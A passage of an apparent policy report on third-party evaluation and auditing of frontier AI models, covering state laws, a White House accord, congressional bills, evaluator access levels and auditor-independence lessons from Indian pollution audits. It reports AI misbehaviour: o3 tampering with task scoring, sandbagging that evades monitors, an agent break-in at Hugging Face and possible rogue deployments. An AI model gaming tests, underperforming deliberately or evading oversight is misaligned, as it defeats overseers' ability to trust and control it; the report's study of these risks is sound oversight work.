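| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
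| Office that receives the incident report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency agency and the attorney general |
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

In all three states, the deadline falls to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Latham & Watkins call the size thresholds in the three laws materially identical. Levi and colleagues give some different figures for New York, including a minimum of 100 casualties for a catastrophic risk instead of 50. These figures seem to come from an earlier version of the RAISE Act.

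Under these laws, a state would see little of an evaluator's work. When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. For Sol, OpenAI could meet this duty with a few paragraphs, and it would not have to send any state SecureBio's report with the DNA-screening result.

The finding would also not count as a critical safety incident. In Latham & Watkins' summary of the Illinois definition, most incidents involve actual harm, such as a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get round controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A worrying test result would rarely qualify. Even the OpenAI agent's break-in at Hugging Face during the summer might not have qualified, because it injured nobody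 and a lawyer could dispute whether the agent had deceived OpenAI.

An evaluator's public results could still help enforcement indirectly. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a company said its model gave no useful help with biological weapons and an outside test found otherwise, California's attorney general would have a reason to investigate. Outside evaluators who want to alert a state in confidence have less protection. The whistleblower rules in SB 315 cover employees responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents, and a contractor at SecureBio or METR would not obviously count as one.

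New York and California may move closer to Illinois. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which Senator Gounardes introduced in May, would add third-party verification of developers' compliance. In California, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, one new measure sets up working groups on standards for auditors, and another creates a state registry and bars unregistered people and companies from offering AI audits. Neither measure requires frontier developers to commission audits. Virginia legislators ordered a study of whether to license auditors.

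### Trusting and verifying

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report published in November, sets out the theory behind California's approach in detail. Legislators who act before they understand a risk may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait, the harm may come first. SB 53 is therefore designed to produce evidence. It leaves developers to design their own risk management and disclose their reasons for it, and it relies on government bodies to verify those disclosures.

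Trusting developers is easier to put into practice than verifying their claims. A state office that receives a framework, a summary and an occasional incident report can compare these documents, but it cannot tell from them whether a company ran its tests properly. The Carnegie report acknowledges part of this problem and says California will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", the supply of people and methods for checking claims. The Illinois audit adds such a check, though a private firm chosen by the developer performs it.

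The Carnegie report describes several choices that California still has to make, such as how much detail a framework must contain. A future auditor would need specific commitments to check, such as a promise to run a named test before each release, with a stated threshold, because a promise to "conduct appropriate testing" is almost impossible to break. SB 315 may therefore unintentionally encourage companies that expect an audit to promise less. Regulators could prevent this by requiring specific frameworks.

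California must also decide how to sort the incident reports it receives. The Carnegie report recommends that the state ensure developers tell it enough about serious incidents, but the narrow definition of a reportable incident makes this harder. The report's contributors know the subject well, and some have close ties to the organizations it concerns. Since finishing work on the report, one writer has moved to California's Office of Emergency Services, another to Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group to OpenAI.

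### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies announced a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (listed in later statements under its owner, SpaceX). Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the commitment as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

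Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* summarises the accord's four points. Companies will monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend) and give oversight staff enough power to stop models from hacking into systems. Outsiders will assess the companies, and an independent committee of each company's board will review internal progress reports. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and nobody announced a way to enforce it.

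The September text had no dates. On December 3, the companies agreed some with the Super Intelligence Force, the administration's AI task force, which the director of national intelligence chairs. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out the timetable:

- By December 31, 2026, each company is to set up an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls.
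- By January 31, 2027, minimum internal standards for those controls are to be in place.
- By the same date, each company will "aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance with the accord.

If the companies keep to these dates, their auditors will start a year before Illinois requires audits. But a company can meet the first deadline by signing a contract, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies also have not committed to sending the results to the government. The board committee reviews compliance, so a critical report could stay inside the company.

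The timing is also odd, because the companies have promised to hire auditors a month before the minimum standards they would audit against have to exist. Each company also sets its own standards, so six auditors could apply six different sets of rules, and the results would be hard to compare.

It isn't clear what the auditors will do. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House statement, via Reuters, as saying the companies will "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". A company could hire an evaluator to test its models or an accounting firm to review its procedures, and say it had kept its promise either way.

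Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported in October that the administration's task force had told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". This instruction is separate from the accord and covers incidents, not audit results. If an auditor found that a company's controls would probably fail but had not yet done so, the company could keep that finding to itself without breaking the accord.

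The government can still put pressure on a signatory that ignores its promises. Its order to Anthropic in June showed that it has forceful tools, and a company that depends on federal goodwill may not want to risk facing them. But this pressure works only if officials know that a company has broken a promise and want to act. Trump's list of agencies that would pursue misuse of AI included the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA. Duball notes that it left out the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive the public.

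The accord could also affect Illinois. SB 315 lets the state's emergency agency accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of its own rules, if the agency finds the federal standards substantially equivalent. The accord is unlikely to qualify in its present form because it is voluntary, sets no deadline for an audit report and has no published penalties. A later federal rule that built on it might qualify, which gives companies a reason to want one before 2028.

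### The bills in Congress

Several proposals in Congress would go further than either the accord or the Illinois law. In December 2026, the newsletter Transformer compared the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each of the three would set up evaluations of frontier models, let the government block dangerous models, and create a regulator in the Commerce Department, which already houses CAISI. None had become law by December 4.

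Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act links tests to decisions most directly. It would require approval before an advanced model is released, so an evaluator's result could stop a launch, as a notified body's refusal can in the EU. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would also let the government block a model, but it sets no binding federal safety standards, so developers and evaluators might find it hard to predict which results would justify a block.

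The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, so officials could learn of a problem from their own staff instead of a redacted report. It is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

A fourth draft, the Great American AI Act, would have the federal government license private auditors. According to DLA Piper (2026), large developers would hire one of these "independent verification organizations" to perform the audit. Developers could still choose among the licensed firms, and the government could presumably revoke a firm's license.

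The three bills that Transformer compared would leave stronger state laws in place, so Illinois could keep its audit requirement if one of them passed. A developer might then face a federal evaluation of its model and a state audit of its conduct in the same year. The two would overlap only partly, because a developer can ignore its own framework even if its model passes every test.

Blocking releases would mean relying far more on the tests. In its overview of the year's proposals from legislators, the executive branch and industry, CDT thinks outside assessment could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in a wider range of expertise. It also warns that evaluations often fail to measure what their designers intend, that nobody can fully foresee how people will use a system, and that experts disagree about which risks matter most. METR's unstable time estimates for Sol illustrate the first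 problem. The Illinois audit is more practical with today's methods because an auditor who checks whether a company ran a promised test depends much less on that test being good. For the same reason, a clean audit offers less reassurance about the model.

### Voluntary or binding?

Supporters of the voluntary approach argue that the companies understand their models best and are already acting. Trump praised their "tremendous self-policing" and said the models were so complex that it was very hard for an outsider to get into them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no conflict between innovation and safety. The vice president also prefers working with AI companies to regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

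Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) sees the accord as a path towards a self-regulatory standard and in many ways a positive step, but acknowledges that it leaves questions about frontier AI unanswered. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, likewise told reporters that the accord was "a start".

Speed is the best argument for voluntary commitments. The companies gave themselves just over three months from signing the accord to hire auditors, whereas Illinois gave them until 2028 and Congress has passed nothing. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technological progress had made the legislative ideas in an earlier House report on AI obsolete. Companies can revise a voluntary standard in weeks, which is useful while auditors are still working out how to do the job, but they can also weaken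 it just as quickly.

Those who want binding audits doubt that companies will report their own failures. Scott Wisor of Secure AI Project complained that AI companies "grade their own homework", according to the blog anintent. State senator Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored SB 315, described the law as "putting responsible safeguards in place before a preventable catastrophe occurs" in remarks that the Illinois Senate Democrats published. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that reducing the harm would take "robust legal liability, regulation" and an end to the race between developers, because the public bears the consequences of unsafe decisions. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

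The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that advised legislators on these measures, compares AI auditors to accounting firms, which stake their reputation on every set of accounts they sign. Its example is Arthur Andersen, which approved the accounts of the energy company Enron and collapsed after the fraud came to light. The example also shows that a law can guarantee an audit takes place without guaranteeing that it is a good one, since Andersen approved the accounts despite mandatory audit rules and long-established standards.

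A shortage of qualified auditors limits both approaches. Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify in Illinois at first, because financial auditors may not understand AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack auditing experience or the necessary independence. The six companies that signed the accord need auditors by the end of December 2026 and will choose from much the same small group.

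The case for compulsory audits is strongest when a company expects a bad report. Under the accord, the company could choose a lenient auditor, let the work drag on or withhold the result without missing a published deadline. Under SB 315, it must have an audit every year, publish at least a redacted version and send one to the attorney general. The voluntary audits of 2027 could still make the law work better by training auditors and showing which promises auditors can check. But Illinois can learn from those audits only if the companies publish enough about them, which they have not promised to do.

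## How much access does an evaluator need to reach a reliable result?

An evaluator needs less access to show that a model can do something dangerous than to show that it can't. If a chatbot writes working instructions for an attack, a tester with an ordinary account has enough evidence. If the chatbot doesn't produce them, the reason could be a filter, training to refuse, a poor prompt or sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). Deeper access lets the evaluator rule out more of these explanations, so a regulator who relies on a reassuring result should ask how much access the evaluator had.

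### From the public product to the model's internals

The lowest level of access is the public product. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluation reports from 2023 to September 2026 and marks three of them, all on Chinese models, "no company involvement". In one, METR found that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models had about the same autonomous abilities as frontier models from late 2024. A government can use such a comparison, and METR needed nobody's permission to make it. But the product is already public, so the test comes too late to affect its release. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) adds that a product's guardrails can hide what the model can do, and that usage limits can leave the evaluator with too few attempts.

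Access through a programming interface (API) before release solves the problem of timing and allows many more attempts, which matters when the behaviour is rare. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts, an evaluator who makes 100 attempts will miss it about 90% of the time, while one who makes 3,000 will find it about 95% of the time. But no number of attempts covers every possible prompt, and the result depends on the evaluator's skill at elicitation. Queries alone are also unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour.

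An evaluator with access to a version of the model without safeguards, such as the one SecureBio received for Sol, can tell whether the model fails a task because it refuses or because it lacks the ability. But this access doesn't rule out sandbagging, because a model can deliberately underperform without refusing.

Reasoning traces, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering, can reveal that it knew an answer and withheld it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites METR research in which automated monitors caught 52% of bad behaviour on average without the traces and 80% with them. But a trace is an incomplete record of what the model computes. OpenAI found that its Astra model, when prompted to underperform, could do so in ways that monitors designed to detect sandbagging missed. Training can also make traces less reliable.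 Anthropic disclosed that, because of a technical error, 8% of training episodes had partly rewarded a model for the content of its reasoning, which may teach a model to write reasoning that looks good. An evaluator who sees only the traces can't tell whether a model was trained this way.

The next level is access to the model's internals, and even partial access helps. Log-probabilities show the probability the model assigns to each possible next word, so an evaluator can calculate the chance of a short, fixed answer without running the prompt 1,000 times. Fine-tuning, or further training on the evaluator's own data, can bring out abilities that prompting doesn't. An evaluator with full access to the activations (the numbers a model computes while processing a prompt) can look for patterns that accompany sandbagging, or alter the model's internal state to see whether a hidden ability appears.

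Full internal access provides the best available evidence that a failure is genuine. But in January 2026 Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues wrote that no outside evaluator had piloted it on a closed model, so the case for it rests mainly on evidence from models whose weights are public. The European Commission can demand such access, and a notified body can do so as a last resort, but the weights would not show either of them how the company uses the model.

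To judge a developer's argument about risk, an evaluator needs access to documents and staff. METR (2026) received an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, so it could judge both the argument and what the company had removed from the public version. In its separate review of Anthropic's argument about automated research, METR objected that a survey on how the model was used provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions, a weakness that no test of the model would have exposed.

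Documents can provide little detail, however. OpenAI once attested only that METR's findings did not contradict its internal results, a statement METR could not check. Fuller records and interviews are better, but they still describe the safeguards as the company understands them. An evaluator inside the company can test whether the safeguards work that way in practice.

### What METR could conclude about o3

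METR's work on o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025, shows how limited access restricts what an evaluator can conclude. According to OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card*, METR tested early versions of o3 and o4-mini over 15 days. OpenAI shared some of its internal results and provided context to help METR interpret its own results. METR estimated that o3 could succeed half the time on software tasks that take a human about an hour and a half.

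METR also caught o3 trying to cheat in roughly 1% of task attempts. In one task, which was to make a program run faster, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs. A model that can raise its score this way might also be able to lower it deliberately, which is known as sandbagging. METR saw no sign of sandbagging in o3's outputs, but OpenAI acknowledges in its summary of the work that it would not necessarily be visible there, and that reliable detection would probably require analysis of the model's internal reasoning.

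According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time*, METR also said that it had used only simple scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work in steps) and expected that more elicitation effort could raise the scores. The estimate is therefore closer to a minimum than a maximum for what o3 could do. METR did not think the results pointed to a significant catastrophic risk, but it called for testing during development as well as before release.

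By early 2026, an exercise with four companies had given METR raw reasoning traces and information on how the companies used and monitored AI. METR concluded that the companies' AI agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start running without permission on a small scale, but could not make these "rogue deployments" highly robust. METR could not have reached this conclusion by testing o3 alone, because it also depends on each company's monitoring and security. METR has since worked inside Anthropic and OpenAI, and its website lists an assessment of how far AI had accelerated Anthropic's research by October 2026.

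Better access has not solved every problem of measurement, as METR's unstable estimates for Sol showed more than a year after o3.

### A common scale for access

The EU's Code of Practice uses the word "appropriate" to describe access, but evaluators, developers and officials can each mean something different by it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues propose three access levels, each including everything in the level below.

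| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | API, versions without safeguards, reasoning traces, control over filters | Adds fine-tuning, log-probabilities and the filters' responses | Adds full access to activations and filters |
| Information | Instructions given to the model, topics in its training data, details of safeguards, statements about internal tests | Adds detailed test methods and tool settings | Adds a breakdown of the training data and full internal test reports |
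| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suitable for | Minor updates or low-risk models | Significant jumps in ability | Major jumps, or releases that depend on the result |

They match these levels to three standards in the Code: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. This is their own interpretation, and they acknowledge that others may read the Code differently. They relied on public information about access, so they may have missed private arrangements. The scale is still useful because a regulator can learn far more about a result from "AL1 access for eight days" than from "independent testing".

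They think developers could provide AL2 today with little security risk. If so, the most useful improvement may be to give outside evaluators routine access to fine-tuning and log-probabilities while methods for safely sharing activations mature.

Brundage and colleagues rank audits on four assurance levels, according to how much the auditor has to take on trust. At the lowest level, which they describe as the peak of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company, while at the highest the auditor can rule out significant deception by the company. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible, so for now even a well-equipped evaluator depends partly on the company's honesty.

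### What a few days can miss

The Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues. METR had 15 days with o3 before the Code existed, which would also have fallen short of the 20.

In a few days, an evaluator can run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses. That usually isn't enough time to design a test for a new ability, build better scaffolds or find out why an attempt failed. If a model fails a hacking task because a tool in the test environment crashed, a hurried evaluator may conclude that the model lacks the skill. The evaluator may also overstate a danger because it has no time to repeat a surprising result.

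A longer test delays the result, and the developer may keep changing the model in the meantime, so the version the evaluator examined may differ from the one customers receive. Deeper access can save some time, since an evaluator with log-probabilities can get precise results from fewer attempts. Extensive documents will not help much if they arrive in the final week of the test.

Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a system can make parts of an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks. This is one reason to keep evaluators inside the company continuously.

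### Working inside the company

The AI Office's January 2027 workshop will discuss embedded assessments, in which the evaluator usually works in the developer's offices on a company laptop. The evaluator can test internal systems, interview engineers, attend relevant meetings and read incident logs. Charnock, Williams and colleagues propose that the two sides agree in advance on access, security, independence and legal protection. The developer would grant further requests for information or give a specific reason for refusing.

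Other industries have long had embedded inspectors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant, and US bank supervisors keep a continuous presence at the largest banks. Those inspectors work for the government, whereas embedded AI evaluators have so far come from private organisations at the developer's invitation.

The first trial took place in March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic testing part of the system that monitors its internal AI agents. The employee found several previously unknown weaknesses. METR described one as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, which suggests that a remote evaluator would probably have missed it.

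The second trial followed the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had planned to stay two days, but needed more time to clarify how OpenAI had assembled the data and to ask for a fuller set of records. Being able to extend the visit and request more records is a large part of the method's appeal.

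The visit also showed that working on site does not guarantee full access. The investigators could not query the model involved, which an evaluator with ordinary API access can do, and they could not examine the infrastructure data directly. They had roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to analyse, and delegated much of the work to AI agents, which were often unreliable and used about $400,000 in computing credits.

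Both companies' chief executives have since promised more access. Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to an embedded team with ongoing access, and Sam Altman committed OpenAI to giving independent evaluators employee-like access. Charnock, Williams and colleagues want such assessments to run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter.

Working in a company's office for months can threaten an evaluator's independence. Evaluators may befriend the staff, come to see problems as they do, or hope for a job there. METR has faced a mild form of this pressure even without being based in a company's office. In its exercise with four companies, it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, although a regulator might have found them useful.

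Proposed remedies include disclosing conflicts of interest, rotating evaluators between companies, and requiring a waiting period before an evaluator may join the developer or a competitor. Rotation is difficult while evaluators are scarce, because each newcomer has to learn the company's systems from scratch. For now, it is more practical to have colleagues who do not work at the company review the findings. The evaluator also needs the final say over the report, because the developer may control the evaluator's laptop, building and notes.

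### Developers' objections

Developers worry most that someone will steal a model's weights and run the model without safeguards. But an evaluator can study activations or fine-tune a model through a controlled interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. This protection is imperfect, because researchers have worked out details of a model's architecture from log-probabilities alone. Working on-site avoids sending login details over the internet. Secure enclaves, which are protected computing environments for sensitive data, may eventually allow deep remote access, but they still need to handle large computations more efficiently.

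Trade secrets are harder to contain because an evaluator who works with several developers may carry know-how from one to another without meaning to. Confidentiality agreements, narrow permissions and separate workspaces reduce the risk. Charnock, Williams and colleagues point out that an evaluator bound by a waiting period could pose less risk than an employee who can join a competitor immediately.

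User privacy becomes an issue when evaluators want to see how a model behaves with real customers. Software can scan many conversations and report totals, so that people read only a small sample. Brundage and colleagues also suggest AI-written summaries of material that is too sensitive to share. Both methods protect users, but the evaluator must rely on software to pick out what matters. The company can also check material before evaluators take it off site, as secure research centres do with health records.

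Hosting evaluators takes time from engineers, lawyers and security staff, though standard contracts and a single contact person would reduce the work. Charnock, Williams and colleagues argue that the benefit of finding serious weaknesses early far outweighs this effort, and cite OpenAI's statement that the Hugging Face incident caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The example shows that incidents can be expensive, but not that an embedded evaluator would have prevented this one.

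The objection with the least satisfactory answer is that a court hearing a lawsuit can order the release of an evaluator's findings, as a US federal court did with a consultant's report on a data breach at the bank Capital One. The evaluator can promise to warn the company and to ask the court for confidential treatment, but it cannot guarantee that the court will agree. While access is voluntary, companies that grant it take on a legal risk that more secretive competitors avoid. Requiring every large developer to give evaluators access would remove that disadvantage.

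### Testing without an invitation

Researchers who test a public model on their own initiative have no agreement with the developer to protect them. Terms of service commonly forbid trying to bypass a model's safeguards, which a safety test may involve. The developer could close the researcher's account or threaten legal action, and in some countries the researcher may also worry about laws against unauthorised computer access.

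The usual proposal is a "safe harbour", a promise to protect good-faith research. Charnock, Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 proposal by Longpre and colleagues for two kinds. Under a legal safe harbour, the developer would not sue researchers, and under a technical one, it would not suspend their accounts. Researchers need both, because legal protection is of little use if they lose their access.

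CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, recommends that organisations publish a policy on reporting vulnerabilities, treat good-faith research under that policy as authorised, and commit not to pursue legal action over it. An AI developer could do the same for tests of its safeguards. But its promise would bind only the developer, so a prosecutor, or another business whose systems the researcher had damaged, could still take legal action. The developer could also withdraw the promise later.

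A legal safe harbour would be more dependable. Brundage and colleagues ask both policymakers and developers to create targeted safe harbours for auditors who follow established best practices. They also want to avoid a "liability gap", in which someone harmed by a careless test has nobody to hold responsible. Good faith is hard to define. Strict conditions could exclude independent researchers who don't have a lawyer, while loose ones could give an excuse to someone who was trying to misuse the model.

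Uninvited researchers have the least access, so their failure to find a danger proves little. But they are the only evaluators the developer did not select. Without a safe harbour, a company that dislikes their findings can end their access by closing their accounts.

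## Who should choose and pay the evaluator?

An evaluator that hopes for another contract from a developer has a reason to be lenient. That reason would be weaker if someone other than the developer chose and paid the evaluator. A large experiment with pollution auditors in India suggests that such a reform can lead auditors to report much more honestly. The reform is harder to copy for AI, mainly because a regulator has no inexpensive way to check whether an evaluator got the right answer.

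### Four arrangements

| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer hires | The developer | The developer, though some evaluators decline payment | Most outside testing of frontier models; the Illinois audits from 2028 |
| The regulator appoints | The regulator | The developer | Notified bodies that assess high-risk systems for the AI Office |
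| A pooled fund assigns | Whoever runs the fund | Developers jointly, the state or donors | The Indian experiment |
| A government institute tests | The government | Taxpayers | The UK's AI Security Institute |

The best argument for letting the developer hire the evaluator is that it already works without a new law. The developer can pick a specialist, supply a version of the model without safeguards and have testing start weeks before release, as OpenAI did with SecureBio. The usual failure is that developers shop for a lenient evaluator. OpenAI and Illinois both rule out fees that depend on the result, but an evaluator can still lose the next contract over a harsh report. The client may also ask too narrow a question. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (Center for Democracy and Technology, 2026) gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools.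 The law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

If the regulator appoints the evaluator and the developer pays, the developer can't shop around and taxpayers don't bear the cost. But a regulator that doesn't know which evaluators are good may keep appointing the same familiar firm, which then has a reason to tell the regulator what it wants to hear. The evaluator could also overcharge a developer that can't go elsewhere, unless the regulator sets the fee.

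A pooled fund goes further because evaluators are no longer paid directly by the company they test. It can also pay for work that no developer would commission, such as repeating a rival evaluator's tests. Its main weakness is that whoever controls the money could influence the evaluators. If contributions are voluntary, a large developer can threaten to stop paying after a bad report, so the fund probably needs a compulsory levy.

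A government institute has no commercial client and can use classified knowledge, for instance about nuclear weapons. Its failures are typically political, because ministers can cut its budget, replace its director or keep its findings secret.

### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996, the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat introduced yearly outside audits for highly polluting industrial plants. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and the state's pollution control board. The rules included strong safeguards. Audit teams needed degrees in relevant subjects and recertification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the board could disqualify an auditor for a false report.

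The board, the auditors and the plants all regarded the reports as unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were evidently skipping some measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative together with the board. Their sample was 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose about half at random for a new system, which ran for two years:

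- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Technical staff from engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They came unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

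The remaining plants kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the researchers had the colleges re-measure pollution at some of those plants too, so they could compare auditors' readings with independent ones under both systems.

Under the old system, auditors reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the colleges found 59% above it. Auditors also placed 73% of their readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the colleges found only 19% in that range. Many auditors seem to have invented figures that would pass without looking suspiciously good. Across all pollutants, they falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

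The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at plants that had not chosen them, so the improvement didn't come just from attracting better auditors. But some false reporting continued. Auditors under the new system still placed 39% of particulate readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the colleges' measurements.

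About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system were also polluting less than the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings normally vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although they had reason to think those readings were genuine.

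The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The dirtiest plants cut their pollution the most, probably because the board kept its harshest penalties for them, while plants slightly over the limit had less to fear.

The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. If a plant can still choose its auditor, central payment won't stop it from looking for a lenient one, and if nobody checks the readings, an assigned auditor can take a bribe or skip the work. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own, but the researchers introduced it for all the assigned auditors at once, leaving none without it for comparison.

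### What carries over to AI

Gujarat's auditors were qualified, had to rotate and could be struck off, but their audits were still largely worthless while the plants they audited chose and paid them. Regulators should therefore not have much confidence in similar rules for AI auditors if developers still choose and pay them.

The pollution board's use of its powers also mattered. In the year before the experiment, the board had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants, so a plant that expected an honest report had a reason to clean up. In the US, where no regulator has to act on an evaluation of a frontier model, better reports alone might change developers' behaviour much less.

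The re-checks are the hardest part to copy. Pollution is easy to measure again, because a second team can sample the same outlet with the same equipment. Re-checking a test of a frontier model requires the same version of the model, the same access and perhaps several weeks of specialists' time. Even then, two honest teams can disagree, for example about how to count cheating, which made METR's estimates for Sol so unstable. If pay depended on matching the second team's result, evaluators would have a reason to use the method they expected that team to use, even if they knew a better one.

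Random assignment also needs enough evaluators who can do the same work. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment and 34 in the second, all certified for the same measurements. An expert in hacking can't take over a test of DNA-screening evasion, and for some risks only one or two outside groups may be competent. Until there are more, a regulator could at least choose the evaluator.

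Partial re-checks are more realistic. Developers could keep a frozen copy of each tested model, and a second team could repeat a random sample of the runs and rescore the transcripts. This would expose invented results and careless scoring, but not capabilities that both teams failed to elicit.

Another way to check an evaluator is to plant something for it to find. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical scheme in which an authority secretly changes what a monitor is supposed to measure, then sees whether the monitor reports the change. This was unnecessary in Gujarat because re-measurement was so easy, but it might suit AI better. A laboratory could train a hidden ability into a model and see whether the evaluator finds it. An evaluator that misses several planted abilities shouldn't be trusted to rule out real ones. One that finds them may still miss real ones, since a planted ability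 may be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

### The PIP breast implants

An assessor can also miss a fraud without falsifying anything. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made silicone breast implants, which EU law required a notified body to assess before they could be sold. PIP appointed TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, to audit its quality system. In 2010, the French authorities established that PIP had been filling implants with industrial silicone that did not meet quality standards. PIP became insolvent, so patients and distributors sought compensation from TÜV Rheinland.

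Elisabeth Schmitt, one of the patients, had received her implants in Germany in 2008. She claimed €40,000 from TÜV Rheinland, arguing that it would have discovered the wrong silicone if it had checked PIP's delivery notes and invoices. A court in Frankenthal found in 2013 that TÜV had not breached its duty of care, and an appeal court agreed, according to the law firm CMS (2017). Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the EU's highest court what the law required of a notified body.

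The Court of Justice of the European Union held in its *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices themselves or read the manufacturer's business records. But if there was evidence that a device might not comply, the notified body had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The court also held that notified bodies are there to protect patients. It left national courts to decide whether a patient could sue one, as Palmer and Campbell point out in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017). The German court rejected Schmitt's claim later that year.

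French courts disagreed about TÜV's liability. An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed a 2013 judgment against TÜV and dismissed the claims of foreign distributors and more than 3,000 other people (Yeo, 2015, *TÜV Rheinland’s legal woes over PIP will strengthen NBs sector*). France's highest court overturned that ruling in 2018, and in 2021 a Paris appeal court found TÜV negligent.

The EU's 2017 medical-device regulation requires notified bodies to inspect manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and to test a sample of devices during the inspection.

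PIP chose and paid its assessor, TÜV, but nothing in these rulings shows that TÜV was lenient to keep PIP's business. TÜV's narrow duties are enough to explain the failure. An evaluator appointed by the regulator and paid from a pooled fund could also have missed the silicone if it had only read the quality manual and visited on days PIP expected.

An AI company could commit a similar fraud by having one model certified and then running a cheaper one for its customers. The AI Act doesn't expressly require unannounced visits, but for many systems a notified body could check without a visit by opening an ordinary customer account and comparing the answers with those of the certified model.

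### Government institutes in Britain and the United States

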